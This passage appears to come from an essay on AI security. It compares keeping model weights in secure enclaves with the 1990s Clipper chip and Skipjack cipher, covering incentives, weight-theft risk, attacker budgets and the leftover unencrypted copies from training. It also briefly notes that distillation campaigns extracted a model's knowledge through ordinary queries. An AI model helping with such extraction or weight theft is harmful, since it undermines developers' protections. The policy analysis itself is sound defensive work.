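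The commercial incentives are also better for sealed weights than they were for Clipper. Clipper's buyers paid for a feature that helped the police but not themselves. With sealed weights, the developer bears most of the cost and gets most of the benefit. Customers may notice slightly slower answers, but they already use closed models without seeing the weights, and an enclave can also keep their questions private from the cloud company.

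A leak of model weights would have much worse consequences than a leak of Skipjack. The NSA could design Skipjack so that users stayed safe after a leak, because their privacy depended on keys that they changed for every call. Nothing comparable protects a model once someone has its weights. Weights are also valuable enough to justify far more effort from attackers. The laboratories in NIST's estimate would spend at most $4 million, while the state attacker in the SL5 draft standard has up to $1 billion.

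An enclave also protects the weights only once the developer has encrypted them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying the unencrypted copies left over from training, or training inside an enclave. Either would be awkward for a developer that is building its next model from the same weights.

Outputs are even harder to protect. When the 1993 reviewers tested Skipjack on an NSA supercomputer, its output looked random and showed no correlation with the key or the original message. A chatbot's answers can't look random, because useful answers have to contain some of what the model has learned, which is why distillation works. *AI Security Priorities* treats distillation as an open problem even for a perfect secure weight module. The three campaigns against Claude used ordinary questions, as Blaze had used ordinary commands, and a model running in an enclave would have answered them all.
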